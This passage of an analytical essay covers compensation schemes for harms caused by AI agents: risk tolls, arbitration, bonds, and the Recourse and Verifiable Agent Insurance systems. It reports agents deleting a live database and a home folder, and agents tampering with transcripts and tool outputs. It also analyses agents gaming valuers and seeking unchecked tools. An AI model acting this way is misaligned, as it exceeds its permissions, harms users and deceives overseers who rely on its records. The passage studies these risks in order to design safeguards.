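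### Fixing the comparison before the act

If an agent is allowed to choose the comparison after it acts, it will choose one that makes it look harmless. Suppose it needs disk space and deletes a photographer's archive. She would value the loss at $9,000. The agent could describe the alternative to deleting the archive in several ways.

| What the agent says it would otherwise have done | Her loss in that case | Harm it admits to |
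|---|---|---|
| Left the archive alone and asked for more space | 0 | 9,000 |
| Compressed the pictures, which lowers their quality | 2,500 | 6,500 |
| Let the disk fill up until it failed | 9,000 | 0 |

All three stories may be plausible, and the agent may be the only one who knows which is true. Chen (2026), in *Foundations of a Time-Consistent Counterfactual Actuarial Runtime for Autonomous AI Agents*, removes the choice. The paper is a theoretical design for software that charges an agent for the risk of each consequential action before allowing it. For every such action, the insurance contract names a safe default in advance, which is the least committing way to pursue the same aim. Instead of sending an email, the agent would save a draft, and instead of deleting a database table it would record the proposed deletion without carrying it out. The operator can't switch to a different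 default once it has seen the charge. The charge, or toll, is

$$c_t(a) = \rho_t\big(L^{\text{do}(a)}\big) - \rho_t\big(L^{\text{do}(a^0)}\big)$$

L is the eventual loss, a is the intended action and a⁰ is its safe default. The function ρ turns an uncertain loss into a single figure. Chen's reference version gives extra weight to large losses, using the formula (1/γ) log E[exp(γL)]. If a deletion has a 1 percent chance of causing a 10,000-dollar loss and γ is 0.0002, the figure is about 310 dollars, although the average loss is 100 dollars. The safe default, recording the proposal, causes no loss, so the toll is 310 dollars. If the operator could name "let the disk fail" as the default, with the same risk, the toll would be zero.

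Chen notes that the toll is well defined only once the contract settles the default, what happens after the action, how to measure risk, which models of the world to use and which actions to count together. Otherwise, an agent could assume that a technician always restores lost files within the hour.

Counting actions together matters because an agent could otherwise reduce the charge by dividing a harm into small pieces. Suppose losing n hours of sleep in a month costs Farid 10n² dollars, since each further hour hurts more than the last. Ten lost hours then cost him 1,000 dollars. If the agent takes one hour at a time and the valuer starts from zero for each, the ten charges of 10 dollars total only 100. In Chen's scheme, each charge is the increase in a running total, so the first hour costs 10 dollars, the second 30 and the tenth 190, and all ten add up to 1,000. This works only for actions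 that the contract counts together, so an operator could still reduce the charge by dividing the deliveries among several companies unless the contract links them.

Chen's toll prices a risk before the act and doesn't measure what a particular victim would accept. Chen also doesn't claim that tolls make agents behave better overall. The useful part here is the rule that the operator must commit to the comparison before it knows what the comparison will cost. A valuer could apply the same rule to compensation and refuse any alternative that isn't in the contract. The contract would need separate defaults for emergencies, because a default such as saving a draft would be useless for a rescue robot.

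### Arbitrators and final offers

Marine salvage already has a working system of neutral valuation. Arbitrators who set rewards under Lloyd's Open Form weigh factors such as the value of the property saved, the danger and the salvors' skill. An arbitrator could use a similar method to decide what the warehouse owes Farid, though a lost night's sleep has no market value to start from.

Both sides have a reason to misstate the loss. Farid may claim 15,000 dollars and the operator may say 4,000. If the arbitrator tends to settle near the middle, each side gains by naming a more extreme figure. Even an unreasonable figure can affect the result. In an online experiment with 732 people, *Time is Money* found that large lump-sum demands from a lawyer led to larger verdicts, as earlier research had found. An operator could name a very low figure, hoping to lower the award.

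An agent has other advantages over someone like Farid. It keeps the delivery records and can write a 300-page report on noise overnight, while he is still looking for a lawyer. Its operator may appear before the same arbitrators every month and learn which ones to propose. The arbitrator should therefore come from a rota, get the records directly and write down a first estimate before seeing either side's figure.

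Final-offer arbitration tries to discourage extreme claims. Each side submits one figure, and the arbitrator must choose whichever is closer to her own estimate. A claim of 50,000 dollars would now simply lose. But the figures still don't become honest. In a model that the economist Henry Farber published in 1980, the two sides don't know the arbitrator's estimate and choose their offers to suit the odds. Let a be the operator's offer, b Farid's, and F(m) the chance that her estimate falls below their midpoint m. The operator expects to pay

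$$a\,F(m) + b\,\big(1 - F(m)\big)$$

The operator wants the payment to be low and Farid wants it to be high. If neither minds risk, and the estimate is equally likely to fall anywhere from 8,000 to 12,000 dollars, the operator offers 8,000 and Farid asks for 12,000. Each figure is closer to the estimate, and so wins, half the time, which makes the expected payment 10,000. If the operator raised its offer to 9,000, it would win 62.5 percent of the time, but the expected payment would rise to 10,125. Lowering the offer to 7,000 would also raise the expected payment to 10,125, because the operator would lose more often.

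So if Farid's true loss is 10,000 dollars, he gets 2,000 too little half the time. He will do worse if he is too poor to gamble, because he will ask for less to be safer. His poverty then affects the valuation, which was supposed to ignore it. He will also do worse against an agent that can predict the arbitrator. If the agent knows that she will say 10,000 and that he will ask for 12,000, it can offer 8,001 and win. Final offers may be a decent way to end a dispute, but a designer should have the arbitrator also record her own estimate, and grant credit against that estimate.

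### Values that owners declare beforehand

Owners could instead set a value on their property before an agent does anything that might damage it. In the 1960s the economist Arnold Harberger proposed that people declare the value of their property for tax, and then have to sell it to anyone who offers that much. The tax discourages owners from declaring too much, and the risk of having to sell at a low price discourages them from declaring too little. Under a similar scheme for agents, Farid might register his workbench at 5,000 dollars and pay a small yearly fee on that sum. An agent that destroyed the bench would owe him the registered value, even if he was by then desperate enough to accept less.

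Without the fee, he would gain by exaggerating. With it, his incentive to be honest depends on how likely an agent is to destroy the bench. Each extra dollar he declares raises his fee, but also brings him a dollar if the bench is destroyed. If the yearly fee is 2 percent of the declared value and the yearly risk is also 2 percent, he gains nothing on average by declaring too much or too little. If the risk is only 0.5 percent, declaring 1,000 dollars instead of 5,000 saves him 80 dollars a year and costs him an expected 20. Owners will therefore understate the value of their property more as agents become safer.

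An agent that can read the register will look for things whose owners declared too little. Some of these owners will be poor and trying to save on the fee, and others will have forgotten to update an entry from ten years ago. So the operator shouldn't be able to see the declared values when it chooses what to do. It also seems wrong to hold people to a figure they gave to save money when they never agreed to let anyone take the thing. I would treat the declared value as the minimum payment and let the owner prove that the thing was worth more. That restores some of the incentive to declare too little, but a designer can avoid this by dropping the fee and having someone check unusually high values.

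None of this helps much with valuing sleep, health or privacy. Few people could say in advance what a month of each is worth to them, and those who tried might give figures as erratic as the judges' awards for blindness.

### Automated valuers

An automated valuer could handle thousands of small claims that no arbitrator would have time for. It might be a simple formula. Avraham proposed that juries start by multiplying a victim's medical costs by a number that depends on age, and depart from the result where justice requires. Such a formula would make awards more predictable and cost little to run. A language model that reads the records and estimates the victim's WTA would be more flexible but harder to check.

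People will misstate whatever goes into the calculation. Under Avraham's formula, Farid has a reason to see more doctors than he needs, and the operator has a reason to dispute every bill. An agent that knows the formula can also choose victims and methods that keep compensation low. Constant ringing in the ears may need hardly any treatment, so the formula would award very little for it, while a broken wrist that heals in six weeks might cost the operator far more. Avraham's juries could correct this, so an automated valuer needs someone who can correct its results too.

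A valuer whose estimates are right on average can still underestimate the loss from the plan an agent picks. Suppose the agent has 20 plans that would each cost someone 10,000 dollars. The valuer's errors are independent and normally distributed, with an average of zero and a standard deviation of 2,000 dollars. If the agent chooses the plan with the lowest estimate, it can expect to pay about 6,300 dollars in compensation. It can do this without lying or tampering with the valuation, because choosing the lowest estimate selects the valuer's largest underestimate. A faster agent that checked 20,000 such plans could expect to find an even larger one.

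To protect the estimate, a designer could prevent the agent from testing plans on the valuer. The agent would commit to one plan and get one estimate, from a model it can't run itself. A second, separately built valuer could check a random sample of estimates, and a person could review any large claim. If the valuer is a language model and the agent writes the description it reads, the agent may include wording that lowers the estimate, so the description should come from the victim or from unedited records. The designer could also add a margin for remaining errors, which the operator would pay.

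I think an automated valuer with these limits would be good enough for lost parking spaces and delayed parcels. Injuries and destroyed livelihoods should go to an arbitrator, probably more than one, given how widely the judges disagreed about the blind man. In either case, the operator shouldn't choose the valuer or pay them directly. A levy on all operators could cover the cost, and Farid should be able to appeal for free.

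## Securing the remedy before the act

Even if an arbitrator values Farid's loss correctly, he may still get nothing if the operator that owes him the money has already spent it. A promise of compensation is worth only what the operator can and will pay after the harm. An agent therefore shouldn't count a payment unless its operator has secured the money before the agent acts, either in escrow with a third party or as a bond that the operator forfeits if covered harm occurs.

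In July 2025, a coding agent from the software company Replit deleted a user's live database during a code freeze, when nobody was supposed to change anything. Replit's chief executive publicly promised the user a refund. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues point out in *Holding Agents Accountable with Verifiable Agent Insurance* (2026) that the user had only the executive's goodwill to rely on. A refund also returns the price of the service, which may have little to do with what the data were worth. Contracts often provide for no more than this. OpenAI's and Anthropic's business terms from mid-2025 capped liability at twelve months of fees, with some exceptions. Under such a cap, a firm that pays $2,400 a year for an agent and loses data worth $90,000 recovers at most $2,400.

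### Operators that cannot pay in full

A court can order an operator to pay more than it owns, but the victim can't collect the difference. Shavell (1986), in *The Judgment Proof Problem*, calls anyone in this position "judgment proof" and focuses mainly on how such people behave before any harm occurs. Someone with $30,000 has no more reason to prevent an accident that would cost $100,000 than one that would cost $30,000, because either would take everything they have.

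In Shavell's model, x is the cost of precautions, p(x) the probability of harm that remains after them, h the harm and y the injurer's assets. Society does best if the injurer minimizes x + p(x)·h. The injurer instead minimizes

$$x + p(x)\cdot\min(y, h)$$

and so takes too little care when y is smaller than h. He also takes on work whose expected harm exceeds its benefit.

Shavell (2005), in *Minimum asset requirements and compulsory liability insurance*, gives the example of someone with 100,000 dollars who has a 1 percent chance of causing 1,000,000 dollars of harm. The expected harm is 10,000 dollars, but he expects to pay only 1,000. Suppose an agent's operator is in this position, the job would earn the operator 4,000 dollars, and a trial run on a copy of the data would halve the risk.

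| | Operator with 100,000 dollars | Operator that can pay in full |
|---|---|---|
| Expected payment for the harm | 1,000 | 10,000 |
| Expected profit from the job | +3,000 | −6,000 |
| Expected saving from the trial run | 500 | 5,000 |

The operator that can pay in full turns the job down, while the poorer operator accepts it and skips the trial run if that costs 2,000 dollars. An operator can also make itself poor on purpose, for instance by running each agent through a separate company with almost no money.

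Insurance would help, but an operator like this has little reason to buy it. If someone with $30,000 insures himself for $100,000, 70 percent of his premium pays for losses that would otherwise have fallen on his victims. So the law may have to make insurance compulsory, as most American states do for car owners. In the example above, $500,000 of coverage would cost $5,000 at a fair price, and the operator would no longer want a job that earns $4,000.

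Insurance can also make the operator more careful if the insurer can observe precautions and adjust the premium. Cutting the risk by a tenth of a percentage point then saves the operator 500 dollars, compared with 100 if it were uninsured. If the insurer can't observe precautions, the operator pays the same premium however careless it is, and insurance may make it less careful than before. An agent's insurer could in principle check the logs to see whether the operator does trial runs, which should be easier than checking how well a power company trains its staff. But the insurer would need logs that neither the agent nor the operator can alter.

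The law can also require anyone who does risky work to own a minimum amount of assets. Shavell shows that the best minimum for society is lower than the full harm. He describes a chemical plant that could cause losses of several million dollars, though its expected losses are only about $100,000. A requirement of $2 million in assets would exclude owners with less who would willingly pay for the expected losses and might run the plant fairly safely. However, a minimum below the full harm does not meet a no-worse-off criterion, because the victim of a large accident would not be fully compensated. A minimum also doesn't reserve money for victims, since an operator may own $2 million when it starts work and owe all of it to a bank by the time someone sues.

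### Environmental assurance bonds

A bond does reserve the money. In 1990, the economists Costanza and Perrings proposed in *A flexible assurance bonding system for improved environmental management* that companies deposit enough to cover the environmental damage they might cause. A company would get its deposit back if the damage didn't happen. If it did, the money would help pay for repairs and compensate the people affected.

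The deposit also shifts the burden of proof from the victim, who must normally prove harm before anyone pays, to the company, which must show that it did no harm to get its money back. Costanza and Cornwell (1992) thought this would rescue the principle that polluters should pay, which had run into long disputes about how much they owed and when. It would also have helped the bakery whose sales records disappeared in the power cut. The operator would have had to explain the missing records to recover its deposit, so its agent would have gained nothing by choosing an hour when the cut would destroy them.

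American law already requires some potential polluters to show that they can pay for future damage. James Boyd, who reviewed these rules, notes that companies had often abandoned their environmental obligations. He concludes that the rules need improvement but have significantly helped to recover costs and deter pollution.

*Limits to Environmental Bonds* (Shogren, Herriges and Govindasamy, 1991) identifies three obstacles to wider use of these bonds: liquidity constraints, moral hazard and legal restrictions. All three would affect AI agents. Liquidity is the most obvious, because a bond ties up the operator's money. An operator might have to deposit 1,000,000 dollars against a harm with a 1 percent chance of happening each year. If it could have earned 5 percent a year on that money, the bond costs it 50,000 dollars a year, while insurance priced at the expected loss would cost 10,000.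 Large firms can afford such bonds more easily, so they may end up running most of the agents.

Moral hazard means that people take less care, or cheat, when someone else bears the loss and can't watch them. A customer who expects the bond to pay for lost data may stop making backups. A designer also can't simply demand an enormous bond to be safe, because common-law courts often refuse to enforce a contractual forfeit far larger than the loss.

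Shogren and his colleagues use farm pollution as their example. Fertilizer runs into a river from many fields at once, so it is hard to tell which farmer should forfeit a deposit. The same problem arises when five agents edit a shared file and the service fails an hour later.

### How Recourse works

*Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, September 2026) describes a system called Recourse. It holds an operator's bond in a smart contract, a program that runs on a blockchain, a shared record that no single company controls. Recourse applies when an action the operator permitted goes wrong and a loss remains after someone has tried to repair the damage.

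The researchers divide actions into reversible, compensable and excluded. The agent's own software can reliably undo a reversible action, such as a change to a file that has saved versions, so nobody needs to be paid. A compensable action can cause a loss, but the loss stays within known limits, agreed evidence can measure it and the bond can cover it. Deleting too many rows from a database is an example if a recent snapshot can restore most of them. Excluded actions include leaks of private data, irreversible transfers and effects on the physical world. Recourse leaves these to strict approval rules because nobody can credibly repair the harm or measure it in advance.

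For each kind of compensable action, the operator registers a contract with eight fields before the agent acts. In an invented example, an agent deletes old bookings from a dance school's database, with the same limit and bond that the researchers used for a database.

| Field | What it fixes | The dance school's contract |
|---|---|---|
| a | The type of action | Delete bookings older than a year |
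| x | The scope | The bookings table only |
| ρ | The method of recovery | Restore last night's snapshot |
| L | The losses covered | Bookings lost for good, and time offline |
| P | The payout rule | 1 dollar per booking and 2 per minute, up to 1,000 |
| B | The bond | 10,000 dollars |
| S | The evidence | Records signed by the database host |
| Δ | The deadlines | Dates for recovery, claims and challenges |

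The agent's software then checks the contract and refuses the action if anything is missing. The action must not be able to affect anything outside its scope. The snapshot must be recent and usable, the evidence must come from sources of the required quality, and the loss must be measurable. The payout rule must give an answer for every possible result of the recovery. Finally, the bond must be large enough for everything that could go wrong at once:

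$$B \ge E_{\text{open}} + P_{\max}$$

E_open is the most the bond might still have to pay for earlier actions, and P_max is the most it might have to pay for the new one. If nine deletions are outstanding at the dance school, E_open is $9,000 and the agent may start a tenth. It can't start an eleventh until one of the ten is settled or the operator adds money.

Suppose the agent deletes 900 current bookings by mistake. The software that connects it to the database makes a signed record of the action, including the state of the data before and after. The snapshot then restores 700 bookings, and a second signed record lists the 200 lost bookings and the 150 minutes the school was offline. The contract calculates the payout only after this second record, at $1 per lost booking and $2 per minute offline, for a total of $500.

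Putting recovery first gives the school most of its bookings back, which it probably wants more than money, and leaves a loss that a program can count. Bindschaedler and colleagues contrast this with a system that takes the bond first and relies on somebody's free-form estimate of the damage. If no valid recovery record arrives by the deadline, the contract freezes the bond, so the operator can't get its money back by doing nothing.

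If the evidence is good and the formula gives an amount, the school claims that amount and backs its claim with a small bond. Anyone may dispute the claim during a fixed period, and if nobody does, the system pays automatically. If the recovery failed, the evidence is weak or the payout needs human judgement, the claim goes to an arbitrator. Recourse rejects the claim if the agent acted outside the agreed scope, or if the loss includes something the contract doesn't cover, such as a leak of pupils' addresses.

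This last rule is awkward for victims, because the worst mistakes may be those outside the scope. If an agent deletes the school's payroll as well as its bookings, the bond doesn't cover the payroll. An operator that wants its agent to credit payments for such mistakes needs separate cover.

The payout formula isn't a neutral valuation either, because the contract prices a booking at 1 dollar whatever the school would lose with it. If an independent valuer puts the 200 lost bookings at 20 dollars each and the time offline at 300 dollars, the school has lost 4,300 dollars and receives 500. The agent may count the 500 dollars as compensation, but it must report that the school is 3,800 dollars short.

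### What the Recourse tests found

Bindschaedler and colleagues compared Recourse with other systems in a simulated database with deliberate faults. They counted each deleted row as one artificial unit of harm.

| System | Harm done | Repaired | Compensated | Left uncompensated |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Permission checks only | 6,796 | 0 | 0 | 6,796 |
| Permission checks and local recovery | 6,796 | 1,796 | 0 | 5,000 |
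| Human approval | 3,967 | 0 | 0 | 3,967 |
| Centralized escrow | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |
| Recourse | 5,464 | 1,796 | 1,198 | 2,470 |

Recourse left 2,530 fewer units of harm uncompensated than local recovery did. Of these, 1,332 came from refusing actions and only 1,198 from payouts. A system without a bond could therefore have achieved more than half of the improvement by refusing the same actions. Payouts covered about a third of the 3,668 units of harm that remained after refusals and repairs.

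A larger bond wouldn't have closed that gap. In a separate test, uncompensated harm was 6,260 units when the bond was half the maximum payout for one claim, and 4,760 when the bond equalled that maximum. Larger bonds didn't reduce it further, because payouts had already reached the limit for each claim. Larger bonds do help when many failures happen together, which operators should plan for because copies of one agent tend to make the same mistake on the same day. A bond of ten times the maximum payout fully covered bursts of up to eight failures, but a burst of 16 left a shortfall of 2,983 units.

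Centralized escrow, in which one platform holds the money, did exactly as well as Recourse because it used the same payout rule. The blockchain is meant for cases where the platform can't be trusted. If the money sits in the smart contract, nobody can refuse to release it after the claim succeeds, outsiders can challenge claims, and the record survives if the operator goes out of business. These are advantages over escrow that the operator controls, but they are smaller if a bank with no stake in the dispute holds the money.

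The blockchain may also be expensive. Settling an uncontested claim would cost 278 dollars, more than half of the dance school's 500-dollar payout, at one set of network fees the researchers assumed. At the fees on their test network, it would cost less than a cent.

Automatic payment depends on somebody checking the claims. When the simulation included inflated claims and nobody to challenge them, losses rose from 3,782 units to 18,853, about five times as much. People may well decide not to check. Let b be the bond behind a claim, γb the bond that a challenger must put up and c the cost of inspecting the claim. A challenger who is right wins b, and one who is wrong loses γb. Challenging pays only if the probability that the claim is false exceeds

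$$p^* = \frac{\gamma + c/b}{1+\gamma}$$

If both bonds are 100 dollars and an inspection costs 20, the challenger must be more than 60 percent sure of winning to expect a profit. If the inspection costs 100, even a challenger who is certain to win makes no profit. Small claims are therefore the easiest to inflate, and somebody may have to pay inspectors to check a sample of them.

All these figures come from a test bed in which the researchers chose the faults, the prices and the behaviour of the cheats. Repeating the main comparison with ten random seeds gave an average reduction of 49.8 percent, plus or minus 12.6 percentage points. That margin reflects only variation within the simulation, so it can't show how the system would perform in a real company. The researchers also connected Recourse to ordinary database, code and cloud software on a single machine. In that setup, only the operator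 could vouch for the records, and under the system's rules such records are too weak for automatic payment.

### Verifiable Agent Insurance

Recourse requires a way to repair and measure each kind of damage. In October 2026, Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues proposed a simpler trigger for payment. In their system, Verifiable Agent Insurance, the company that provides an agent promises to keep certain rules and pays a fixed sum if it breaks one.

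In the paper's example, an email assistant may write only to people on a list. The provider registers this promise with a payout of 0.1 ether, a digital currency, and deposits a reserve of 1 ether in a smart contract. The provider can't change the rule, the list or the payout afterwards without registering a new promise. While the assistant works, the provider's software keeps a record, called the trace, of every tool call (a request to another program, for example to send an email).

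The provider keeps the trace, so it could alter the evidence before a claim, and so could the agent. Hua and colleagues cite an investigation by METR, which evaluates AI systems, into an attack by OpenAI agents on the company Hugging Face. The agents had looked for ways to tamper with their transcripts, and in about 7 percent of the transcripts under review they had altered what their tools returned. Verifiable Agent Insurance therefore computes a digital fingerprint of the trace after each new entry, signs it and sends it to the user. If anyone changes an earlier entry, the fingerprints no longer match.

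A user who thinks the agent broke a promise files a claim and puts up a small bond. The contract sets the payout aside, and the provider has three days to send the trace to an independent verifier, which runs a program to check it against the rule. If the program finds a violation, the user gets the payout and the bond back; otherwise, the provider keeps the bond. The user also wins if the trace is missing or doesn't match the fingerprints, so the provider gains nothing by losing the evidence. As with environmental bonds, this shifts the burden of proof to the party that holds the records.

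In tests on three existing collections of tasks for agents, the checking program found at least one violation in 63.6 percent of the runs that contained any. Changing two of the test environments so that agents recorded things like a user's permission in a structured form raised the share to 79.8 percent. False positives, meaning runs without a violation in which the program reported one, rose from 6.7 to 7.4 percent.

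The average combines very different results. About 60 percent of the violating runs came from a test called AgentDojo, in which attackers try to trick agents into specific acts, such as sending them money. The program caught 93 percent of those runs. On simulated customer service, where agents had to follow an airline's or a shop's policies, it caught 18 percent, or 60 percent with better records. Many of those policies depend on what the customer said, which a program can't easily check. In one false positive, a user asked the agent to email hotel details to his wife and gave her address in the message. The program reported a violation because the address wasn't on the list.

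The labels behind these figures aren't certain either. For two of the three collections, three language models voted on whether each run broke a rule. Human annotators agreed with the vote on 27 of 30 sampled runs in one collection and 24 of 30 in the other.

In the Replit case, the system could have identified the deletion as a violation if the provider had listed the database tool as destructive and recorded that nobody had approved its use. It would have worked less well if the agent had run a general shell command, as another agent recently did when it wiped a user's home folder. The trace can show whether the user approved the exact command, but not which files it destroyed.

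Even a correct verdict doesn't establish how much anyone lost. The payout is 0.1 ether whether an email to the wrong person does no harm or ends a career. An agent may count that payout as compensation only against a neutral valuation of the actual loss.

The reserve may also be too small. Recourse refuses an action if the bond couldn't cover the maximum payout, but Verifiable Agent Insurance requires only that the first deposit cover a single payout. The provider decides how much more to add. A reserve of 1 ether covers ten claims of 0.1 ether, so if the assistant makes the same mistake with 1,000 users, 990 of them must wait until somebody adds money, which may never happen. A dishonest provider could also trigger violations in its own sessions and collect the reserve before real victims file. Hua and colleagues acknowledge this and expect the damage to the provider's reputation to discourage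 it, but that may not deter a company that is about to close.

The *Agentic Risk Standard*, which Hua, Peng and colleagues (2026) set out in *Quantifying Trust*, is closer to ordinary insurance. An escrow account holds the agent's fee until somebody has checked the work. If the agent needs control of a customer's money before anyone can check the result, the customer can also buy cover from an underwriter, who may require the agent's provider to post collateral. In the paper's example, a customer wants to change 10 US dollars into Canadian dollars. The underwriter charges a 20-cent premium and asks the provider for 1 dollar in collateral. After a covered failure, the underwriter reimburses the customer's loss up to the policy limit.

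An underwriter partly solves the liquidity problem, since the provider no longer has to deposit the whole sum. But cover is optional, and a customer who declines it can sign an override and accept the full risk. This is reasonable if only the customer's own money is at stake. If the customer understood the risk, the override counts as their prior consent to it, but not as consent from anyone else.

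### People outside the contract

All three systems mainly protect people who already deal with the operator. Recourse is built around a customer, an operator and a company that supplies the software tools. Verifiable Agent Insurance accepts claims only from the person registered for the session, and the Agentic Risk Standard pays the customer who ordered the job. Suppose one of the dance school's lost bookings belonged to Noor, who spends 60 dollars on a train to a class and finds that her place has gone to someone else. The school can claim for the missing row, but Noor has no claim on the bond and may never learn that an agent caused the mistake.

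A user's interests may conflict with a stranger's. If a user tells an agent to send abusive messages to a neighbour, the agent may break its provider's promise, but only the user can claim on the bond. Under a no-worse-off criterion, the neighbour counts as much as the user, so the agent can't treat the neighbour's loss as covered just because the bond holds enough money.

Car insurance offers a better model, because it protects the driver and also pays the people the driver hits. Shavell also mentions public funds in New York and New Jersey for accident victims who can't collect what a driver owes them. A similar scheme for agents could let any injured person claim against the operator's bond, with a common fund for cases in which the bond has run out or nobody can identify the agent. Strangers would need a way to find the right bond, such as a public registration number attached to everything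 an agent sends or changes. They would also need the relevant part of the trace, but the verifier might have to read it for them because it may contain the user's private data.

Another gap is that these systems take money from the operator without changing what the agent itself counts as permissible. An agent that doesn't know about the bond will plan as if it didn't exist. If the operator trains it to maximize profit after forfeits, it will treat the bond as one more expense. Recourse blocks actions that fail its checks, but those checks are outside the agent, so an agent that still prefers the blocked result may look for a tool they don't cover.

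A designer who wants the agent itself to respect the no-worse-off criterion has to put the condition into its decision rule. When the agent relies on a valuation, it should treat a loss as covered only if the money is already secure and the affected person can claim it. Securing the money doesn't by itself make the act permissible.

### Whether a bond becomes a price

If a contract sets an exact price for a harm, an operator may decide that causing the harm is worth the price. This isn't always bad, since liability rules work the same way, but most bonds make the operator pay less than the full loss.

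One reason is the limit on each payout. The dance school's contract pays no more than 1,000 dollars, so once the agent has deleted 1,000 bookings, deleting another thousand adds nothing to the payout. Even a rich operator then has the same incentives as Shavell's injurer with too few assets. Verifiable Agent Insurance pays at most once for each promise in a session, so after the email assistant has written to one person who isn't on the list, it can write to 500 more in the same session without increasing the payout of 0.1 ether.

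Imperfect detection further lowers the amount an operator expects to pay for breaking a promise. Suppose a violation costs a user $10,000, the payout is also $10,000, and the system catches 63.6 percent of violations. The operator then expects to pay $6,360 per violation, so it expects to profit from one that earns $7,000. In practice it would probably expect to pay even less, because some users won't notice the harm or won't bother to claim.

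Raising the payout to about 15,700 dollars would bring the expected payment back to 10,000. But more than a third of the victims would still get nothing, and a payout above the loss gives users a reason to trick the agent into breaking its promise. Hua, Tsuchiya and colleagues accept claims from users who do this, because they think an agent should follow its rules whatever a user tells it.

Bonds are safer when they cover mistakes in an activity that is already permissible. The dance school agreed to the removal of old bookings, and the bond pays if the agent removes some current ones by accident. But the payout is the same 500 dollars if the agent deliberately deleted everything because sorting the bookings would have taken longer. The agent's record should therefore show the harm and the payment separately, and a forfeit shouldn't erase the violation. If an operator keeps forfeiting money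 for the same kind of deletion, a reviewer independent of the operator should be able to stop its agents from making such deletions, even if the bond is still fully funded.

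## Harms that no payment offsets

Escrow and bonds ensure that money is available, but money protects a victim only if it can make up for the harm. An agent that kills someone shouldn't be able to count any payment, however large or well secured, as offsetting the death. A designer who adopts this rule has to decide which harms it covers and whether an agent may ever risk causing one.

### Irreversible harm and uncompensable harm

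A harm can be irreversible and still be compensable. If a robot breaks a mass-produced vase, nobody can restore it, but the owner can get an identical one for 20 dollars and a little trouble. People often treat the two properties as one, perhaps because death is both irreversible and uncompensable.

A disruption can also end and still leave a loss that money doesn't make up for. Suppose an agent mistakenly locks a man's phone for two days, and his mother dies in hospital without being able to reach him. The phone works again, but he has lost his last chance to talk to her. An agent therefore can't show that a harm was minor just by restoring the system it disrupted.

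Neither lost time nor lost trust belongs as a whole on a list of uncompensable harms, because payment can make up for some cases of each. Lost time is always irreversible, yet people sell their hours every working day. If an agent's error wastes a customer's afternoon, a fair payment would usually cover the loss. The son's two days are different because of what he would have done with them. Lost trust varies in the same way. A supplier that let a client down may win the client back with a discount and an outside audit. But if an agent forwards a woman's private messages to her sister, paying the sister won't repair their relationship and may insult her.

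A harm is uncompensable if the equation that defined willingness to accept has no solution. With u for the victim's utility and w for her wealth before the harm, no finite payment m then satisfies

$$u(\text{harmed},\ w + m) = u(\text{unharmed},\ w)$$

Whether a large enough payment could offset a harm depends on how much good money can do the person harmed. Farid, who lost sleep because of the warehouse, had a logarithmic utility function, which has no upper limit. Any finite loss to him could therefore be offset by a large enough payment, though a loss of 10 units of utility would take about 880 million dollars.

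Now take Lena, a violinist with 40,000 dollars, and suppose that money can raise her utility only so far:

$$u = 100\cdot\frac{w}{w + 10{,}000} - H$$

H is the size of the harm, and is zero if she is unharmed. Her utility when unharmed is 80, and no amount of money could raise it above 100, so no payment can compensate her for a harm of 20 or more.

| Size of the harm (H) | Payment that restores a utility of 80 |
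|---|---|
| 10 | 50,000 |
| 15 | 150,000 |
| 19 | 950,000 |
| 20 or more | None |

Small everyday choices won't show whether a real person is more like Farid or Lena, because both functions assign a price to small losses. The functions differ only on large losses, such as a violinist losing a hand. People almost never agree to such losses for money, so a designer can't use market data to determine which harms are uncompensable.

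Applying the formula separately to each person would also be unfair. Compensating someone who has 10,000 dollars for a harm of 15 would take about 8,600 dollars, but no sum would compensate someone who has 90,000 dollars, because their utility is already 90. An agent could then offset injuries to poor people by paying them, but could not do the same for rich people. It seems better to use one list for everybody.

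### Replacing means and substituting ends

A person may have good reason to object to an exchange even if the payment would leave her as well off as before. In his 1995 essay collection *Utilitarianism as a public philosophy*, Goodin distinguishes two kinds of compensation. Means-replacing compensation gives someone another way to pursue the ends she already had, such as an artificial leg, or an assistant who reads to her after she has lost her sight. Ends-displacing compensation offers her different satisfactions that she values as highly as what she lost. Goodin's example is a Mediterranean cruise for someone who has been bereaved. If the cruise works, she is as well off as before but "differently off".

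A painter may sell an irreplaceable canvas because she would rather have the money. If an agent instead destroys the canvas and pays her the same sum, economists would normally see no difference, since she values the two outcomes equally. Goodin thinks it matters that someone else forced the exchange, shifting her from one of her projects to another without asking. He objects that this makes her life less coherent and violates her autonomy, and compares it to a stranger selling your house without permission and defending the sale by saying he got an excellent price. The autonomy objection is stronger because, as Goodin concedes, some people don't want a coherent life.

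Existing compensation schemes mostly replace means. Goodin cites a late-1970s survey of 18 kinds of financial support for ill and injured people in Britain. Most replaced income or covered extra expenses, and only four or five paid anything for pain, suffering or lost faculties. This fits his view, though governments may also have wanted to save money.

His distinction gives a designer a category of harm between breaking the vase and causing a death. If an agent destroys something that has a close substitute, a neutral valuer can price the substitute and the agent can count the payment as compensation. If it destroys the only letters Lena has from her grandfather, a payment can leave her equally well off only by giving her something else to enjoy. The agent should count that payment only if she agreed beforehand, because then she chose the exchange.

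The substitute also has to arrive in time. In a chapter of Chapman's *Compensatory Justice* (1991), Goodin says that compensation must be complete, swift and certain for people to carry on with their plans. A replacement violin is worth much less to Lena if it comes a week after her audition.

People sometimes claim that a loss is beyond price when it may not be. The Roskill Commission, which compared sites for a third London airport, asked residents what price would just compensate them for moving away. Eight percent said they wouldn't move at any price. Goodin doubts that they would have been worse off in every sense with 5 million pounds for a house worth 5,000. He thinks they meant that no money could replace the friends they would lose. If an agent's designer treated every such answer as proof that the harm can't be compensated, anyone could block a project by giving that answer. But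 the answers may well be sincere, and Goodin sensibly responds that the government may have good reasons to build the airport anyway, but can't tell these residents that the payment leaves them nothing to complain about.

He makes the same point about payments after a death. A government should compensate the widow of a soldier killed by a sniper, but it shouldn't use the amount of that compensation to decide whether to buy its soldiers protective jackets.

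In the same book, the philosopher Gerald Gaus takes the objection that payment can't make up for using someone and applies it to every wrong. He thinks payment can't fully compensate even the owner of the mass-produced vase if someone broke it out of contempt for her. But he accepts that an aggressor can compensate for the harm, and a no-worse-off criterion measures only harm.

### Pricing a death as many small risks

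We don't need a theory of ends to see that money can't compensate a person for their own death, because the dead can't use it. Broome (1978), in *Trying to value a life*, applied economists' compensation test to death, in the strict form that requires the gainers to pay the losers in full. No finite payment can compensate someone who will die immediately and can't leave money to anyone.

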